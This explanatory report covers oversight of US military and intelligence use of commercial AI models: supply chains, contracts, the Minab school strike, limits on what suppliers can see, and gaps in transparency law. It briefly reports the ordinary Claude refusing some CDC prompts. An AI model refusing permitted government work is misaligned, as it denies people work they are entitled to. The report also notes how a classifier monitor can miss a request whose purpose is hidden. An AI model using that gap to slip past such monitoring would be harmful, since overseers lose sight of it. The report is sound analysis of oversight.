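# Oversight of military and intelligence use of commercial AI

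## How commercial AI reaches military and intelligence users

Commercial AI consists of models and services that private companies build mainly for the general market and then sell to government or adapt for its use. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, which learn patterns from huge bodies of text and then produce text, code or actions. The US Defense Department, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department of War, has had versions of all four. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, much of it built in the military's own laboratories. By September 2026, 1.7 million did, and they were using commercial models. Both figures come from James Mazol, a senior research official, as reported in *GenAI.mil attracts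 about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

Overseeing military and intelligence use of commercial AI means deciding what officials may do with the models and checking what they actually did. Both tasks are harder with a model made for the general market because the supplier has its own rules, the same product can draft a memo or help rank targets, and some of the work happens on networks closed to outsiders.

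### From the developer to the analyst

Claude's route to military and intelligence users is the easiest to trace because a lawsuit put its arrangements on the public record. The chain below is as of early 2026, before Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over terms.

Anthropic trains Claude for ordinary customers and makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the differences in its undisputed facts. The ordinary version has three layers of protection: training that steers the model towards human intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. In Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard is a monitor that records a risk score for each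 prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. One practical reason for a separate version is that the ordinary Claude can refuse government users' prompts, as it did with some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

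The model then needs computers to run on and usually has to be built into a larger system. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with the cloud host Amazon Web Services and the data-analytics company Palantir to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own product. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov through partner platforms like these since March 2025.

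Security approvals come next. A Defense Department agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department also grades cloud systems by "impact level", based on how sensitive their data may be. In June 2025, Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified but controlled information. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 6 as covering material up to secret and Level 7 as covering "highly restricted data". Material classified secret or above belongs on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with clearances. In March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on the department's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive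 Relief* (2026).

Ownership of the computers at this point in the chain is disputed. Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that Mazol wants data centres that the government owns and contractors operate, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Joshua Marcuse argues instead for secure use of truly commercial infrastructure. Marcuse directs defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which sells cloud services.

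The end users are analysts and planners, who typically work in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence in one place. The military has used Claude within Maven to speed up target analysis, generate other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). An analyst can use Claude this way without dealing with Anthropic. Court filings from June 2026 revealed that the military had also used a government version of Grok within Maven during the Iran war.

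The contracts do not run in the same straight line as the software. There are at least four sorts:

- **Developer and platform partner.** The partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work. Its limits are purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.
- **Defense Department and integrator.** Palantir's Maven contract is the main example. The department raised its ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025, and a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported.
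- **Defense Department and developer.** In July 2025 the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, xAI and Google also struck deals that month.
- **General Services Administration and developer.** This agency does much of the civilian government's buying. In August 2025 it arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, and it cancelled the arrangement after the dispute.

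Finding out which terms govern a single query in Maven may require reading two or three contracts signed by different parties. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to make the terms uniform by ordering that every department contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it.

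### The scale in 2026

Most Defense Department staff access commercial AI through GenAI.mil, a portal the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the military edition of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information. Delivery times vary widely. OpenAI announced its version in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), more than six months before users got it, whereas Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and to the military on the same day in May.

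Usage has grown fast, but reported counts differ. The department reported 1.3 million users on 1 May. Both Marcuse in August and Mazol in September said 1.7 million, and Mazol added that about half a million of them used it almost every day. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. Mazol compared his 1.7 million with a workforce of 3 million, which is 57 percent, while Marcuse called the same number 42 percent of the defence population, which implies about 4 million people. These figures suggest that more than half of the department's own staff have tried the platform and perhaps one in six relies on it.

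On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified Level 6 and Level 7 systems for "lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven because the department added Oracle a few hours after the first release (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic, whose dispute was then under way, is not among the eight.

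The companies on the list play different roles in the supply chain. OpenAI and Google develop models, as does SpaceX now that it includes xAI. Oracle is chiefly a cloud and software company, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Reflection, a young developer, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned its selection in July in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026). A company can also sign an agreement before its service is working. In late September, Mazol still described extending frontier models to the secret network, the top secret network and the even more tightly restricted special access programmes as a future step.

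### Four kinds of use

Arguments about military AI often go wrong because people have different activities in mind.

Office work is the most common use. Staff use GenAI.mil for back-office tasks and have built at least 100,000 "agents", small assistants that carry out a series of steps. According to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress. Most mistakes in this work are ordinary, but a wrong figure in a report to Congress matters to anyone who relies on such reports for oversight.

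Intelligence analysts sift large amounts of material to work out what is happening and who is involved. Their sources include satellites, drones, social media and bulk data bought from commercial brokers. Some of the bought data concerns Americans, which raises worries about domestic surveillance. A model can combine location records and posts into an account of someone's movements and habits, and can do this for far more people than any team of analysts could.

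In decision support for targeting, software proposes, locates and ranks targets, and people decide whether to strike. The Brennan Center wrote that the military reportedly used AI for all three tasks in Iran, and also to assess whether a strike would be legal. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That figure shows how fast people were approving strikes, but not how much of the work the software did or how often it was wrong. Public evidence on accuracy is limited and dated. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

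Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. Much of this technology does not come from the general market. The drone maker Anduril, for instance, runs its aircraft on its own AI. But a contract clause allowing any lawful use would leave a supplier of commercial language models no contractual ground for keeping them out of such weapons.

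These distinctions are harder to draw within a single product. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A restriction on Maven as a whole would therefore affect supply clerks as well as targeting officers, and overseers can learn little about its other uses from its approval for one.

### What each agency controls

The Defense Department decides which AI it buys, which networks the AI runs on and who may use it. The Brennan Center estimates that the department has put at least $75 billion into AI-driven programmes since 2016, excluding secret ones. The department's central AI office leads its AI deployments and houses the Maven programme. Until recently it was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026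 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", but the new term did not change existing regulation, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

The intelligence community consists of the agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts communications and is part of the Defense Department. The agencies control what they collect and how they search it, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues internal rules on matters such as buying commercial data. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, now covers both defence and intelligence use of AI.

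The Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US Trade Representative mostly have authority over companies and trade, and none of them ordinarily tells a commander or an intelligence officer how to use a model the government has already bought. Commerce's export-control bureau decides which advanced chips and other sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad. Its standards institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, which tests AI models. The FTC polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a supplier that misled customers about its model. The Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices.

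### Rules and decision processes

Proposals for oversight differ in what they try to fix in advance.

A technology-specific rule applies to a named technology or capability. For example, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence, no matter how much the summary influences a strike.

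A use-specific rule governs what a technology is used for, regardless of which technology it is. For example, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill the Brennan Center supports, would bar agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process, whether they use the newest AI model or a spreadsheet.

A cross-agency decision process sets out who decides and how, but the outcome depends on the case. In export licensing, for example, a company applies to the Department of Commerce, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application. If the departments disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees and finally to the President.

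Real instruments mix these forms. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review certain weapons case by case before approval. All of those officials, however, work for the department that wants the weapon.

### Five views on who should oversee

One camp would leave decisions about military use of commercial AI to the chain of command, from the President down to the commander in the field, limited only by law. A second would let suppliers set limits by contract, arguing that they know best where their models fail. A third wants Congress to restrict specific technologies and uses by statute, regardless of who is in office. A fourth would have several agencies, including defence, commerce and trade regulators, decide together, so that the department that wants to use a model does not rule alone on its own request. A fifth holds that none of these parties can be trusted to check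 itself, and that independent bodies with access to the records should check them.

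## Why these uses are hard to scrutinise

To check a single query that an analyst ran in Maven during the Iran war, an overseer would have to find out that the query happened, what the model answered, what an officer did with the answer and which rules applied. Each step can fail for a different reason. The event is secret, even the model's makers have a poor understanding of how it works, the supplier usually has no record of the query, the contract is unpublished, and many transparency laws exempt national security.

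### Secrecy around an opaque technology

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the problem as one black box inside another. The outer box is the classified decision-making of the national security agencies. Congress has few staff and limited expertise to check it, and the courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI itself, because users and even programmers generally cannot follow how a model arrived at a recommendation. An inspector with the clearance to read every document in the file may still be unable to say why the software ranked one building above another.

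Deeks expects that lawyers will find it harder to tell whether a use of AI was legal, that policymakers will find it harder to judge the advice behind a decision, and that it will be less clear who is responsible for errors. She also expects the executive, which can already avoid explaining itself by citing classification, to gain a second excuse: that nobody can explain the AI's output. She worries that, even when officials act in good faith, secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink because they have the same biases as everyone else.

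*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, explains that government lawyers who assess an AI-assisted operation will struggle to trace the data that trained the system, especially when a contractor did the training. The review also notes that legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks said that members of Congress depend on the executive for information and that courts have to wait until somebody brings a case. A person who does not know that software picked them out is unlikely to bring one.

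The best-documented and gravest case so far is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against the country. It killed more than 150 people, including an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

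By March, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the Minab school strike (The New York Times, 2026). The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Lawmakers said that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In July they still had not seen the investigative reports, despite repeated demands (KEYT), and they demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

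Most of what the public knows about the causes of the strike on an Iranian school comes from leaks. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed those findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one of several contributing causes. The Los Angeles Times, whose account appears in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that the United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the relevant systems were not connected.

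That history makes the AI's share of the blame hard to work out even in principle. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, but Maven combines several AI tools with existing intelligence, and an outdated database entry would have misled even a careful human analyst. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, while The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts imply different degrees of responsibility, and nobody outside the classified network can check which is right.

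### What the supplier can see

Even the company that built a model may be unable to see how it is used on a classified network. When an ordinary customer uses Claude, the prompt goes to servers under Anthropic's control, so the company can scan it, keep a record and close the account. Fortune (2026) explained that on a classified network, the prompt went to systems that Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated and that Anthropic's staff could not access.

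An Anthropic executive stated in court in March 2026 that its staff cannot log in to a department system to modify or disable a model during an operation, and cannot see the prompts or data that military users enter. The company can supply an update only if the government and the cloud provider both approve, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). In April it told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it had, because it was rebutting the government's claim that it was a supply-chain risk, as Newsday noted. Still, its account fits the undisputed facts in the California case, including that the monitor in Claude Gov produces risk scores that Anthropic cannot read.

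An integrator such as Palantir makes it harder for the developer to see how its model is used. An analyst works in Palantir's interface, and Palantir's software can send material to Claude and show the answer on a map beside other data. Even a complete record of what Claude received and returned might not show who asked, what else was on the screen or whether anyone acted on the answer.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed how little the company knew about the Minab strike when he said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, Bloomberg). He added that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that a human makes the final decision and he thought the principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web found the two statements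 difficult to reconcile, and it is right. Amodei could know that Maven's procedures require human approval, but without records from that morning he could not know whether the person who approved this strike had time to examine it. Central Command says it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that at that pace human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

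OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating its own safety systems. These include classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by type and can flag prohibited ones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

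If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. But a classifier examines text. It may catch a request to track a named American, but a request to tidy a table of coordinates is harder to detect as a breach when nothing in the table shows its purpose. Cleared staff who noticed a breach could not simply make it public. Outsiders cannot check the terms of the arrangement either, because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract before releasing it.

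Microsoft's experience in Israel shows that a supplier may not know how its technology is used, even when it runs the computers. In May 2025, after press reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced the result of a first review, for which the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud service, Azure, or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds that other providers supported.

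On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Unlike the first, it found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services, and Microsoft switched off some of the unit's subscriptions.

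The second review reached a different result because outsiders had told Microsoft where to look. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the message announcing the cut-off, Microsoft's president thanked the Guardian for reporting that drew on sources with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments" (Smith, 2025). The company and its lawyers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, and never opened the ministry's files. The barrier was a promise to the customer, and a commercial cloud company has good reasons to keep such promises, since hospitals and banks rely on them too.

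Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and listed five improvements, including stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These two measures are sensible for a company that does not read its customers' data, since they collect information before the sale and from staff who deal with the customer, but they would not reveal what the recordings contained or how the unit used them. By then the data had reportedly left the Netherlands, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

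### New uses without new purchases

Overseers get several chances to question the purchase of a conventional weapon. The military states what it needs, Congress funds a programme, testers try the product and lawyers review it. Each stage depends on knowing what the product is for. A general-purpose model may go through these stages only once, for a purpose that covers nearly everything, and users can then give it new tasks by typing a different request.

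A contract's stated purpose can be broad, as in the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

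One family of AI models can be used for very different military tasks. Staff on GenAI.mil use OpenAI's models for memos. In January 2026, the Defense Department launched a $100 million competition for technology that turns a commander's orders into directions for a swarm of drones. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. Translation is a routine task for a language model in both settings, but a mistranslated order to a swarm could kill someone.

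Some new uses do prompt a review. Adding deliverables to the 2025 contracts required signed amendments. OpenAI says that serving intelligence agencies such as the NSA would take a new agreement, and Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. Each of these checks depends on a formal change, such as a change in the contract, the customer or the category of weapon. An existing user can put existing access to a new use without triggering any of them. If an analyst who has been summarising shipping reports starts asking the same model to rank buildings, there may be no new document for an overseer to read.

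These uses are also hard to report to Congress. Patel points out that existing models for notifying Congress, such as those for covert action, assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run in the background all day, and somebody would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs are worth reporting. Patel also doubts whether members and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate the material.

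In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers made matters worse by focusing on the wrong danger. They say the debate about AI and national security had fixed on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armed forces were adopting AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where its failures already endangered civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

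The paper's main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Almost no model in existence in 2024 reached the higher threshold, so the reporting duties did not cover the commercial models that armed forces were then trying out. The paper also criticises the use of training compute as the measure, because it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A smaller model tuned on military data may be better at a narrow military task than a larger one. Limits on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would not help much either, because attackers can extract training data by querying a model and studying its answers.

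Commercial models learn from large amounts of information about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from brokers. The same information is valuable for surveillance. The paper therefore describes these models as a link between commercial data and target lists, and concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

Parts of this argument have held up. Within 18 months of the paper, a commercial language model was helping to find points of interest in a war. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but the criticism applies to any rule triggered by model size, because a model's size doesn't indicate who uses it or for what. The evidence for the claim about personal data is weaker. The paper's examples of deadly error are the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which, as Khlaaf and colleagues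 acknowledge, are not general-purpose models. Public descriptions of Maven emphasise fresh data from satellites, phones and social media, which analysts could feed to a model that had memorised no personal information.

In the policymakers' defence, a weapon that could kill hundreds of thousands of people deserves attention even if the chance of AI helping to build one is small. Washington also paid some attention to its own uses of AI. In October 2024, the month the paper came out, a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, ordered agencies to list the national security systems with a high impact on rights and safety. The stronger complaint is that rules for military users mostly produced documents for other officials, whereas rules for developers produced some public information about models.

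### Unpublished terms

An outsider could learn from the contracts who may use a model, for what, and who keeps the records, but the contracts are difficult to obtain. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to get more than 400 pages on the four 2025 agreements, many of them heavily redacted. The pages included one contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies when it published in September 2026. The lack of an oversight section in the released Google and xAI documents therefore does not prove that those companies never agreed to one.

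The form of the agreements makes scrutiny harder. The department made the 2025 deals as prototype projects under "other transaction" authority, which Congress created partly to attract companies unused to government contracting. Such agreements are exempt from most standard procurement rules, so a reader cannot assume that the usual clauses apply without seeing the text. Federal law also lets the department withhold, for five years, proposals and technical information that companies submitted in confidence when seeking these agreements.

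Documents released in error or in part can be hard to verify. Two papers in The Intercept's set indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts, supplied by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. They may well be right, but readers cannot confirm this without the unredacted contract. They face the same difficulty with the clauses OpenAI chose to publish on its website without the rest of the agreement.

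Trade secrecy can keep information from the government itself. In a Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub question whether the Defense Department has the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. Elsewhere, the Brennan Center has warned that military staff may be unable to inspect a company's targeting algorithm for hidden biases that cause it to mistake civilians for military targets. In 2025 the Army described a battlefield communications system by Palantir and Anduril as a "black box" because it could not tell whether unauthorised users were getting into applications and data. The Army has apparently reduced the problem since. The case concerned access controls, not a language model's reasoning, but the Army was already planning to rely on the system when it discovered that it could not see inside it.

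### Where transparency laws stop

The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, requires them to list their uses of AI publicly each year, but only for systems outside national security. Homeland Security and the FBI therefore publish information about some of their tools, including through privacy assessments. The memorandum NSM-25 required inventories of national security systems too, but Patel notes that it had no provision for publishing them. Under the memorandum, oversight officials were to release unclassified versions of their annual reports as far as practicable. NSPM-11 has since replaced NSM-25.

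The military's own inventories are secret, according to Toh and Ayoub, and Defense Department bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their spending on AI. Unclassified spending still reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. But budget lines show only what projects cost, and someone interested in Minab needs to know what a particular tool did to a particular list.

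Two exemptions to freedom-of-information requests are especially relevant to military and intelligence use of commercial AI. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information about defence or foreign policy, and Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A contract between an army and a software company can contain both. In The Intercept's documents, the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted the added deliverables. A requester can challenge the use of either exemption in court, at some expense, but judges tend to defer to officials on Exemption 1.

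Europe has stricter AI law but a similar gap. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells a general model to European businesses keeps its civilian obligations, such as documenting the model, even if a defence ministry is also a customer. But the act's preamble explains that using a civilian system for defence falls outside the law. European regulators could therefore have detailed documentation of a model and no power under the act to ask what an air force did with it. The exclusion follows the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

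The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights and democracy that opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence entirely under Article 3. The exclusion for national security is weaker. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Intelligence agencies therefore remain bound by existing human rights obligations, but the convention gives citizens no new way to find out whether the agencies meet them.

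These exclusions remove the paperwork, such as registers, assessments and notices, from which an outsider might learn of grounds for complaint. They do not make an otherwise unlawful military use lawful. The laws of war still apply to a strike, and the US Constitution still applies to surveillance of Americans.

### The case for secrecy

Defenders of the present arrangements reasonably reply that secrecy protects operations, and that for AI it protects more than the time and place of an attack. An enemy who knew that a targeting system was bad at recognising tanks in snow would move its tanks in snow. Records of what analysts asked a model could expose their sources and the gaps in their knowledge. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that adversaries can probe publicly available commercial models for weaknesses that carry over to the military versions built on them. If so, announcing the exact model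 behind each system would help an attacker choose where to probe.

The second half of the reply is that cleared people scrutinise these uses on the public's behalf, so the public does not have to see them itself. These people include agency lawyers, inspectors general, and members and staff of the congressional committees on defence and intelligence. The Minab investigation partly supports this. If the leaks are accurate, officials with access reconstructed much of what went wrong, including the overreliance on AI, which no journalist could have established from Anthropic's or Palantir's public statements.

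Yet the same case shows that clearance alone does not guarantee access to documents. Members of Congress could not get the report from the command whose strike was under investigation. The Senate Armed Services Committee eventually produced a version of the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. Restricting funds gives Congress real leverage, but it is slow and blunt, and in this case it depended on a catastrophe that was seen around the world. A less visible error, such as a model adding the wrong person to a watch list, would not prompt the same effort.

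Agencies can protect operations without keeping everything secret. Patel cites the example of the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. After Congress ordered officials to review the court's important opinions for declassification, the public learned from redacted versions how some secret programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Delay, summary and redaction can each make disclosure less risky, though they work better for an opinion on what the law permits than for a log of recent targets.

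### What a checker would need

For any given use, whoever does the checking would need four kinds of record, and at present different parties hold them.

| Record | What it should show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The request, the model version, the data supplied, the answer and the human action that followed | The Defense Department or agency, with the integrator and cloud host |
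| Contract terms | Permitted uses, who may monitor them, who keeps records and what happens after a breach | The parties to each contract, often two or three contracts for one use |
| Test results | Error rates for the version in use, under realistic conditions | The department's testers, the developer and the integrator |
| Incident reports | Failures, near misses and warnings, with what officials did about them | Units in the field, and the supplier if anyone tells it |

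Logs matter most and are the easiest to get wrong. An investigator of the Minab strike would need Claude's prompts and answers, but would also need to know which tool put the school on the list, how old the imagery was, what the approving officer saw and how long the officer looked at it. That means joining the model's log to Maven's and to the strike record. The volume would be enormous, so somebody, preferably outside the unit under examination, would need rules for choosing which chains of records to examine.

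Contract terms are easier to check because they are finite and already written down. A reviewer with security clearance could read all the contracts behind one deployment in a few days and find out, for instance, whether the developer, the integrator and the department each believe another is doing the monitoring.

Anthropic told the appeals court that the department can test its models before deploying them, so test results exist in some form. Testing Claude alone would not be enough, because errors can also arise from the way Maven supplies data to it or displays its answers. Toh and Ayoub report that the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. Under the 2025 contracts, the department asks the AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future products. The companies know their models best, but they also have an interest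 in selling them. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments.

Incident reports would cover what logs and tests miss, and bills in Congress would make some of these reports compulsory. But reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them, and the 2019 note about Minab did not reach anyone who could.

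## The view that the chain of command should decide within the law

When a strike goes wrong, identifiable people answer for it. An officer approved it, a commander set the procedures, the defense secretary runs the department and voters chose the President. Supporters of the chain of command want the same officials to make decisions about AI. They argue that a software company's managers should not decide which missions their product may serve, because those managers cannot be court-martialed or voted out of office.

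Supporters add that the law already binds the people in the chain of command. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks on military targets that would do excessive harm to civilians. Soldiers who break these rules can be prosecuted. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes limit what agencies may collect about Americans. None of these laws makes an exception for decisions made with a language model's help.

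Supporters of this view also worry about reliability. A unit that relies on software for its defence needs it to keep working. If the supplier could switch it off during an operation, soldiers' lives would depend on the judgment of a company far from the fighting, or on anyone who had broken into its update service.

The worry about reliability is the hardest to answer. It is a good reason to forbid remote off-switches, but a weaker reason to reject limits that a company states before it signs, since the department can then buy from someone else. The existing law that supporters appeal to also has gaps. US law sets no tolerable error rate for software that proposes targets and no minimum time for an officer to examine each one, and agencies can buy some data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Accountability depends on somebody finding out what happened, and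 the inquiry into the Minab strike was still unpublished nearly eight months later.

The Trump administration has turned this view into policy through two documents, Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

Hegseth signed the strategy memo on 9 January. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes much of it and calls it a "complete shift from principles to timelines". Courtney, a Navy engineering officer writing for a symposium on defence purchasing, broadly supports the memo's aims.

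The memo launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles. It gave the department's AI chief the power to release any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. The chief must also get vendors' newest models into service within 30 days of their public release, and the memo makes this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

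The memo's any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's usage policy without replacing it, leaving only the law and the department's own rules as limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted that the same order implied the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

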